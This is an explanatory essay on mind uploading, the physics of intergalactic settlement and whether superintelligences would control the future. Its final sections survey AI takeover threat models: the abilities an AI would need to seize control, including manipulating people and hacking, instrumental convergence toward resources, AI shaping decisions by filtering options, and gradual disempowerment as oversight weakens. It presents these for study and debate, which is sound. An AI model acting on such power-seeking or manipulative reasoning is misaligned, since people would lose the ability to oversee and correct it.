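Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* that a human mind run on a computer would probably be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did, so your behaviour never changes. If the fully electronic brain is not conscious, your consciousness must have disappeared suddenly or faded gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended a full inner life. If it faded, you would at some point have only faint experiences while sincerely insisting that they were as vivid as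 ever, even though your reasoning was working normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that your consciousness would probably remain.

A critic can reply that the chips guarantee you will say the same words whether or not you are conscious, so what you say during the operation is not evidence that you are. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that these patients have impaired judgement, whereas the person in his example reasons as well as before. This makes fading consciousness seem strange, but it doesn't rule it out. The thought experiment also assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, and the worm's neuropeptides suggest that neurons do more that is relevant than pass on electrical signals.

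Other philosophers and scientists tie the mind more closely to its physical basis. John Searle argued that simulating a brain no more creates a mind than simulating a storm makes anything wet. The best reply is that some simulations do reproduce the real thing, as when a simulated calculator really adds, so the question is whether consciousness is one of these cases. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer would have almost none whatever program it ran. Even if this is right, engineers might be able to avoid the problem by building hardware whose parts are physically connected like neurons.

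A stricter view holds that consciousness requires a body that has to keep itself alive. Defenders of uploading can reply that a model could include the body's chemistry and its signals to the brain. But someone who thinks life itself is essential will regard the modelled body as another simulation, and no test of behaviour could settle the disagreement.

### Would it be the same person?

Suppose a scanner copies your brain without harming it. The upload wakes up with your memories, but you are still here, and the two of you start to lead different lives. It seems clear that the upload is someone else. The upload would have been exactly the same if the scanner had destroyed your brain, so it is hard to see how your death could have turned it into you.

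Chalmers also gives an opposing argument. If doctors replaced 1% of your brain with electronic parts each month, you would probably survive each operation, and after 100 months your brain would be fully electronic. If you would survive that, you might also survive if the operations took days, or minutes. When the replacement is fast enough, it looks much like destructive uploading. Chalmers does not think either argument settles the matter, but he considers gradual uploading the safer choice.

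The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity matters less than we think, and that we should care instead about whether someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us. Two people can both have those connections to you, even though they can't both be identical to you. This deals with the logical problem, but it may not comfort someone who is told that their scan has succeeded and that they, the original, will now die.

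Some philosophers, such as Eric Olson, believe that a person is a human animal. They think no upload could be the original person, because an animal can't become a computer file. Their critics point to brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say you had moved with it, which suggests that we don't identify people with their whole bodies. An opponent of uploading could accept this and still insist that the brain has to survive.

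### Uploads as superintelligences

Whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original, matters a great deal to anyone thinking of uploading and to how others should treat the result. Whether uploads could gain power depends less on these questions, because an upload that was not conscious, or was a different person, could still invent things, run companies and command armies.

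A fast enough upload would be a speed superintelligence even if it had no better ideas than the original person. A million copies could together form a collective superintelligence. Communication delays within the hardware would eventually limit an upload's speed. A signal that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain would have to arrive in 10 nanoseconds in an upload running a million times faster. Light travels only three metres in that time, so the hardware would have to be very compact.

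Making an upload better at thinking would be harder. Adding neurons would not be enough, since elephants have about 257 billion, three times as many as people, and don't think better than we do. But researchers could change one copy, compare it with the original and restore the earlier version if the change failed, which no one can do with a living brain. If the upload were conscious, each failed change could harm it.

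The first superintelligence could therefore be a former human being, or a group of copies of one, with memories of a human childhood. If it came to control the broad course of the future, the claim that superintelligences will do so would still be true.

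## How far and how fast could settlement of space go?

Uploads and other machine minds would be much easier to send to the stars than people. They need no air or food, can stay switched off for millions of years, and weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that one gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold roughly all the world's data and the contents of every brain in Britain. They argue that a civilisation could use the energy of one star to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. Most of the journeys would take billions of years, and the plan relies on machines that nobody has built.

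### Self-replicating probes

A probe that can build an industry from local rock doesn't have to carry one with it. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. It needs a set of instructions, a constructor that follows them to build a new machine, and a copier that then duplicates the instructions for the new machine. Without its own set, the new machine could not reproduce.

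In 1980 Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-replicating starship. Its replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it would gather fusion fuel slowly. That year the physicist Frank Tipler used the idea of self-replicating probes to argue that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. He calculated that such probes could explore the galaxy in less than 300 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so the probes of any older civilisation should already be here. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a sensible civilisation would never release machines that multiply without limit.

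The probes would spend nearly all of this time travelling rather than copying themselves. A population that doubled every 500 years would outnumber the galaxy's 250 billion stars in about 19,000 years.

### Taking Mercury apart

Tipler's probes spread from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead launch probes from home directly to every galaxy within reach, which takes an enormous amount of energy. They would get it from a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury:

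1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the energy goes into throwing material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining it or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors that weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre. It takes five years to make them and put them in orbit.
4. The new collectors beam a third of the sunlight they catch back to Mercury, and the mining speeds up.

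On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to make about 670 more square kilometres. After six rounds of such growth, the collectors would surround the Sun, and the full calculation gives 31 years. Even if each round multiplied the collectors only tenfold, surrounding the Sun would still take only a little over 80 years.

Heat is a bigger problem, because most of the planet would be dismantled in the last four years. If even half of the energy used became heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 °C to radiate it away, which would destroy the mining equipment. But the launches don't require a complete swarm. Collectors that caught a ten-thousandth of the Sun's light would need only about a ten-thousandth of the material. They could power any of the launch plans below within seven years, if the probes' cargo is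 as light as the plans assume.

### Launching and slowing down

Electromagnetic launchers would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only to stop. The fuel required follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

Δv = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the rocket's thrust per unit of fuel as a fraction of c, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, such a rocket needs a mass before braking about a million times its mass afterward. Each kilogram delivered therefore adds about 1,000 tonnes to the launch mass, which is why the settlers' low mass matters so much.

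Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and builds a large structure that makes more acorns. They also calculate the energy for a 500-tonne replicator like Freitas's.

| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch speed (share of light speed) | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Mass of each probe at launch | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
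| Greatest distance reached (light years, at today's spacing) | 4 billion | 7.6 billion | 13 billion |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Launch time with a complete swarm | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Launch time with 500-tonne replicators | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |

The paper's title comes from the fusion column. On arrival, each replicator would land on an asteroid or planet, copy itself, build a new Dyson swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach almost every star.

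### The assumptions behind the result

Several assumptions carry this conclusion, and some of them are weak.

- **Replication.** A very small machine has to build a whole industry, and it has to make nearly every part itself. If 1% of each new machine had to come from home, ten tonnes of computer chips would support only 1,000 tonnes of machinery, and growth would then stop.
- **Rocket efficiency.** Armstrong and Sandberg name this, with dust, as the most vulnerable part of the design. If the fission rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, a probe would have to weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 31. A fission rocket also can't keep running as it shrinks to 30 grams, because even in ideal conditions a chain reaction needs the best part of a kilogram of uranium.
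- **Dust.** At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the area of the probe's front and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31, which the plan rounds up to 40.
- **Endurance.** The machines have to work after billions of years of radiation. They might repair themselves or carry spare parts, but the oldest spacecraft still in use have been flying for less than 50 years.

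The dust calculation assumes that each probe can fold up to a frontal area of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne fission probe that narrow would be about 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A wider probe would hit far more dust, although it could also carry a shield.

With ten times as much dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes instead of 31. Armstrong and Sandberg say that travel beyond our small group of galaxies would then become "problematic". But by their formula, a probe that went a tenth as far would face the same odds as before, and it could then build new probes and send them on.

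Together, these problems make the six-hour figure unrealistic. It is much safer to conclude that intergalactic settlement needs little energy by cosmic standards. Even the 500-tonne replicators would need only about 1,000 to 11,000 years of sunlight, if the rockets worked as assumed.

### Where the technology stands in 2026

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second. Half the speed of light is nearly 9,000 times faster. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached 192 kilometres a second near the Sun in December 2024, or 0.06% of the speed of light.

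Launch costs are a smaller obstacle. At list price, SpaceX's Falcon Heavy can carry cargo to low orbit for roughly $1,500 a kilogram, compared with over $50,000 on the Space Shuttle. Putting 500 tonnes into Earth orbit at the Falcon Heavy price would cost about $750 million, though Mercury is much harder to reach.

Manufacturing in space has barely begun. In 2024 the company Varda brought back crystals of an HIV drug that it had processed in orbit. By then, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover had made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw ore, even on Earth.

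### What one star could run

The Sun radiates about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, around 30 trillion times the 12 trillion watts that people use. One second of its output would meet humanity's present energy needs for about a million years.

If a civilisation used this energy for computing, *Landauer's principle* would set a limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's whole output could power about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

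*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) uses a much lower estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for each star, which allows more than 100,000 erasures per operation. It assumes that emulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one star could run 10²⁵ human minds at normal speed, about a million billion times the number of people alive today. If an emulation had to track the concentrations of molecules within each neuron, which the 2008 roadmap estimated would take 10²⁵ operations a second, the star could still run 10¹⁷ minds.

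Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so computers that erased fewer bits could do more with the same energy. Colder computers would also use less energy per bit erased, but they radiate heat more slowly, so a machine at half the temperature needs 16 times the surface area to radiate the same power.

A civilisation might get more computing from its energy by waiting for the universe to cool. Ord notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that in about 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be a trillionth of what it is now, and in theory the same energy would then power a trillion times as much computing. He treats this as an upper bound because hardware may not work at such temperatures, and some physicists have questioned whether waiting would help.

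### What delay puts out of reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg's count is lower, partly because they used a figure from *A Map of the Universe* that includes only bright galaxies.

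About three galaxies become unreachable every year. This sounds urgent, but it is only about one part in five billion of the total.

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 or so in our Local Group |

Speed matters more than an early start. The number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of a probe's speed, so probes travelling at 10% of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth of the galaxies reachable at light speed. Increasing the speed from 50% to 51% of light speed would add about 6% more galaxies, enough to make up for roughly 300 million years of delay. Probes that stopped on the way and accelerated again could go up to twice as far as those in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which gradually lose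 speed as space expands.

These limits depend on dark energy, which drives the acceleration, staying constant. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that it is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no limit to how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

### Bostrom's argument for safety over speed

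The term "astronomical waste" originally meant the loss from delaying space settlement, though EA Forum's *astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use it for the loss from never expanding. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, which he took to have 10¹³ stars. With 10²⁵ minds around each star, it could support 10³⁸ lives a century, so each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives. If the settlers were biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

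Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1% of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point. Ord's figures support the same conclusion, since it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the reachable galaxies.

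The comparison assumes that waiting is safe. If civilisation faced a 0.1% risk of destruction every year until it spread beyond Earth, a ten-year delay would lower its chance of survival by about one percentage point. The case for caution would then depend on whether the extra time reduced later risks by more than that.

It also assumes that creating more happy people is good in itself. Bostrom considers people who reject this and care mainly about those who already exist or will exist anyway. They have a stronger reason to want advanced technology soon, because people alive today will die of old age unless it arrives in time. They would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe.

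### Why is nobody here already?

If settlement is so easy, we need to explain why we see no aliens. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950, "Where are they?" Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

We may see no other civilisations because there are none. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that their absence seems puzzling only when guesses are treated as certain. In their example, nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations. An empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the galaxy turns out empty 21% of the time,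 because a few very low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, given realistic uncertainties, above all about how often life begins. Taking into account that we have seen no other civilizations raises these estimates to 53–99.6% and 39–85%, depending on what the lack of sightings is assumed to rule out. The researchers conclude that this lack is mainly evidence that life is rare, and is little evidence about whether we will go extinct or whether interstellar travel is possible.

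That last conclusion depends on how likely other civilisations seemed beforehand. Suppose you think settlement has a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it is, any other civilisation would have reached us by now. If you also give other civilisations a 50% chance of existing, the fact that none has reached us should lower your estimate of feasibility to about 33%. If you had been 90% sure they existed, it should fall to about 9%. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would therefore make the absence of visitors much more worrying for anyone who hopes to settle space.

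Robin Hanson argues that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. The model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, most of it should arise much later, around stars that live far longer than the Sun. But if some civilisations expand and fill the universe, no new ones can arise in the space they occupy, so any species that arises in an empty region has to be early.

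The model has three unknowns: how often such civilisations appear, how many unlikely steps they need and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate that they already control 40–50% of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so their light reaches us only shortly before they do. They also already control most places from which they would be visible. If this is right, each civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so our share would be well under 1% of Ord's 20 billion.

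The estimate of their speed assumes that they visibly change the galaxies they occupy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without doing so, and that the evidence rules out only conspicuous civilisations. Ord describes how a civilisation could stay hidden by delaying visible work in each galaxy until its light can no longer reach anyone outside the region the civilisation will settle. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes were subtle, we could infer nothing about the speed of expansion from our empty sky. They suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders instead.

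### Would advanced minds want to expand?

Settling distant galaxies would bring the people at home almost nothing. Sending a message to a galaxy a million light years away and getting an answer would take two million years, and no answer could ever come back from beyond about 8 billion light years. For this reason, some writers expect advanced civilisations to stay within a small region and do all their thinking there.

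Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a lack of interest would have to be universal to prevent settlement. A single group that wanted to spread its way of life, escape its rulers or survive a war at home could launch probes. Even a government with no use for other galaxies might occupy them to stop rebels or rivals from doing so.

This is a good reply when many groups have access to the launchers. It is weaker if a single superintelligence or government controls them all, because that controller could prevent every launch from home and would then have no rebels to chase. Its only remaining reason to expand would be fear of rivals elsewhere in the universe.

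## Why would superintelligences, rather than people, decide the broad course of events?

The claim that superintelligences will decide the broad course of the future can mean two things. The *workforce claim* is that they will do the inventing, planning, managing, fighting and other work needed to carry out anyone's aims. The *values claim* is that their own aims will prevail over people's.

Suppose people vote to settle the galaxy, and superintelligences design the probes, mine Mercury and run the launches. The workforce claim would then be true because superintelligences did the work, but the values claim would not, because people chose the goal. Both claims would be true if the superintelligences settled the galaxy for a project of their own that nobody had asked for.

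The workforce claim needs fairly weak premises: superintelligences exist, they do most important work better and more cheaply than people, and people use them. The values claim also requires that the systems have aims of their own that differ from people's, and that people fail to correct them. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) warns that machines in charge of the future might have different values from ours. Machines that shared our values could in principle take control without that risk.

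A superintelligence that does the work for people can end up choosing their aims too. A government that asks a superintelligence what its options are will see only the ones the system chooses to list. If no official can check the list, the system influences the decision even when it is trying to help.

### The comparison with other apes

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way.

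The reading notes *Superintelligence 8* quote an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom attributes human power to a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain, but Davis objects that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them, and Davis asks whether a superintelligence might stand in the same relation to people.

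A commenter on those notes suggests that humans became powerful because they got better at storing and passing on knowledge. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they could not have built a power station. If culture is the source of human power, a machine would not gain that power just by being cleverer, but it might by learning faster from others. A child needs years to learn to read and count, while a company can copy everything one AI system has learned into a million others.

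Another weakness of the comparison is that people can design AI, train it and keep a switch to turn it off, at least at first, while gorillas had no such control over humans. The history of apes therefore gives some reason to think that more capable minds can gain power over others, but very little reason to think that people will lose control of minds they have built.

### Who holds the labour and the resources?

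Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bases his argument on economics. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), he predicts that growth will become much faster, human wages will fall steeply, and human values will no longer be the only ones shaping the future.

Christiano considers the fall in wages the most robust of these predictions. Eventually machines will do everything a person can do, just as well. People might still pay each other for some services, but most new goods and ideas would come from machines. In his optimistic scenario, people get a share of this wealth mainly because they own some of the machines, so property would replace work as the main source of their economic influence.

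Christiano bases his third prediction on the observation that few forces push the future in a consistent direction. People do because they have goals and act on them, unlike asteroids and earthquakes. Companies have goals too, but they consist of people and the law requires them to serve people. He says it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources for a mission that interested no human. But if machines did the managing and investing, a company could pursue such a mission even though nobody wanted the result.

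Supervision would also get harder. Christiano imagines some of the world's 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and later 70 trillion. Even if everyone on Earth spent eight hours a day supervising, each worker would get about 29 seconds of attention a day at first, and less than three later.

Christiano calls this prediction more speculative than the other two and thinks people are more likely to prevent it by coordinating. He also doubts that any of the three changes will come in "discrete jumps". His argument therefore doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Suppose, for example, that human effort stays at 1 unit, while machine effort starts at 0.01 units and doubles every year.

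| Year | Human effort | Machine effort | Machines' share of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 7 | 1 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 10 | 1 | 10.24 | 91% |
| 17 | 1 | 1,311 | 99.9% |

Machines do half the work after about 7 years and 99.9% after about 17, even though their growth rate never rises and people work as much as before.

But doing more of the work does not necessarily bring more control. Computers already do almost all the world's arithmetic, but people still decide what to calculate. The shareholders of a large company may do none of its work, yet they stay in charge because they can judge the results, replace the directors and rely on the courts to back them.

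A company run by superintelligences could weaken each of these powers. The shareholders might not understand the accounts, every other candidate to run it might also be an AI, and the courts might depend on AI to interpret the law. In the example, the machines' share of the work in year 17 is the same whether or not people have kept these powers.

Who owns the machines could also matter for a long time. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), Christiano argues that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting effects.

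### Strategic abilities and the pursuit of resources

Bostrom's book lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning to overcome opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so being the best hacker in the world would not be enough. An AI might not need all six at the start, because if it were very good at AI research, it could give itself the others. A large enough lead could amount to a decisive strategic advantage.

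These abilities do not explain why an AI would want control. Bostrom (2012) offers two theses to explain this in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi.

According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can usually achieve more if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. An AI calculating pi, for instance, could use extra resources to build more computers.

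Even a modest goal can lead an AI to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that they meet the specification and acquiring equipment for more checks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI has no reason to stop if checking doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about.

Bostrom argues that a single superintelligence would have reason to settle space even if it cared only about its home planet, because it could use resources from elsewhere to strengthen its defences and calculate better ways of running the planet. But this argument is weak for the most distant galaxies, from which nothing could ever be sent home.

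Bostrom also describes cases where agents might not seek more resources. An agent that can't travel through space easily may find that expansion uses too many resources, and one that starts late may find that rivals have already taken everything. If a superintelligence suspects that other powerful ones exist, he thinks its reasons for seeking resources become complicated in ways nobody fully understands. So the argument applies most clearly to a superintelligence with no rivals.

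The argument also applies only to systems with open-ended goals. A system that had to finish a task by Friday within a fixed budget, and had no goals after that, would gain much less from taking over a power station. The argument does not show that developers will build systems with open-ended goals. Resources would also be useful to a superintelligence that faithfully served people, so we could not tell from its expansion whose aims were prevailing.

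### Delegation under competition

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI seeking power. In its account, economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they tend to suffer if they neglect people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every known society.

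In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and therefore depend less on their people. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, which suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, so it may be better evidence about whether old institutions survive than about whether new ones would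 develop.

Competition would encourage people to delegate decisions to AI even if they disliked doing so. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 10% a year. The other has people review every decision and grows by 5%. The second company's share of their combined business falls from a half to a third in 15 years, and to about 9% in 50. As in Christiano's argument, this requires only a lasting advantage for those who delegate, not an intelligence explosion. Countries that rely on human generals and officials could face the same pressure from rivals.

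People might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The payments would continue only as long as the government wanted to make them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence politics and culture.

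The warning signs might come late. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. They also distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Living standards alone would not reveal the relative kind.

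This argument does not establish the values claim, because every AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. Competition between companies and states could produce an outcome that doesn't match any person's or machine's aims, and it could still be a disaster for people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, so much of the remedy would lie in how society uses AI and meets people's needs.

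The argument assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several gradual scenarios and finds that they all combine gradual social change with uninterrupted improvement in AI. If AI stopped improving while it was still worse than people at important tasks, governments and companies would continue to need people.

AI research shows early signs of delegation, as coding agents can now write and edit entire files on their own. Anthropic has acknowledged that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

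### Could institutions keep people in charge?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, not as a rival species. They think it can transform society while people stay in control. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous can lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly.

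Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be able to run a bank, but it can move money only if someone gives it access. People today have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but far more power because they have better tools, and AI can be another such tool. People can stay in control without approving every action if they limit what a system has access to, monitor it, audit it afterwards and install automatic shut-offs.

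In the example of the two companies, the careful company might grow faster than its rival if unsupervised AI made expensive mistakes. Competition would then favor companies that control their AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have good reasons to keep AI under control, but Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight to become a handicap as AI decisions get better and faster. Both could be right at different times, since supervision is most useful while AI is unreliable and people can still spot its errors.

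In *AI Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined most work. He notes that radiologists are still in demand, though nobody has identified an ability at which they outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

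*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how normal this future would be. It describes an interview in which Narayanan imagined AI making most of the decisions that a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook makes now. People moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and the post asks what they would move to if machines took over mental work too. If Narayanan is right, the workforce claim could be largely true in business even if people remained formally in charge.

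AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the essay more directly. It argues that advanced AI would spread quickly, that AI progress has no strict speed limit, and that controlling systems whose aims differ from ours would not be enough to keep us safe. The disagreement about speed matters a great deal for the next few decades but less for the long run, because slow adoption would delay the delegation of decisions to AI without showing that it will stop.

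Because Narayanan and Kapoor reject a sudden takeoff, they deliberately look no further ahead in *AI as Normal Technology* than the scenario they describe. They expect to be able to plan better for whatever follows once that scenario has arrived. They published a companion guide in September 2025 and are expanding the essay into a book.

Property could also keep people in charge, because an AI system that earns a fortune for its owner does not own the fortune. But property rights depend on governments, which enforce them and can change them. Christiano expects machines to be able to argue plausibly and persuasively that they deserve equal moral standing, and he doubts that an increasingly cosmopolitan society would readily deny them rights. People could therefore give up some of their control voluntarily, and might be right to do so.

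### Would superintelligence have to be an agent?

Drexler, who proposed the molecular factories, objects to Bostrom's picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that most writers wrongly model superintelligent systems as single minds pursuing goals. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform some kind of task, such as translating documents, designing proteins, or helping engineers build new services. Together, these services could do everything a superintelligence could do.

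A translation service can be far better than any human translator without having goals for the future. Without such goals, it has no reason to seize resources, so instrumental convergence gives us little reason to fear it. People could speed up AI research in a similar way, by using many specialised tools to improve other tools. Drexler accepts that people could also build agents, but *Comprehensive AI services* quotes him as calling them "a class of service-providing products" and saying that progress does not require them.

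Drexler's proposal weakens the case for the values claim but fits the workforce claim well. In the abstract of *Reframing superintelligence*, he expects AI to automate human tasks gradually and perhaps completely. The proposal also doesn't weaken the argument about competition, since companies and governments could come to depend less on people whether they bought one agent or many services.

The usual reply is that customers will want agents. Somebody has to choose the services, combine their results and deal with surprises, and a company that leaves this to AI saves the cost of a human coordinator. An investor might prefer one system that can find its own ways to make money to a set of tools that each need instructions. By 2026 the demand was clear, and OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents heavily in their own work. But those agents still carried out tasks people gave them. Their popularity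 shows that developers will build agents, but it doesn't show that the agents will have lasting aims of their own.

Drexler revisited his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*. He said that language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract account of how AI would develop fitted reality quite well. The rise of agents could be read as evidence for or against that account. Companies sell them as products alongside other services, as he expected, but agents are also taking over some of the coordination he hoped people would keep.

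### Refusing to build superintelligence, or building it more slowly

Superintelligences can decide the course of events only if somebody builds them. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute says the prohibition should stay in place until there is strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably".

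More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists. Signatories disagreed about whether it called for a ban. The Daily Beast quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The text supports both descriptions, because it would stop development now and allow it later. It does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how governments would enforce the prohibition.

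There is some evidence of public support for a ban. A commenter on a forum post about the statement (plex, 2025, *Statement on Superintelligence*) quotes a poll in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development and 64% wanted proof before anyone developed superhuman AI. But we can't tell from a poll how many people would still support a ban if it cost them money or a rival country ignored it.

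AI company leaders proposed weaker measures in 2026. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

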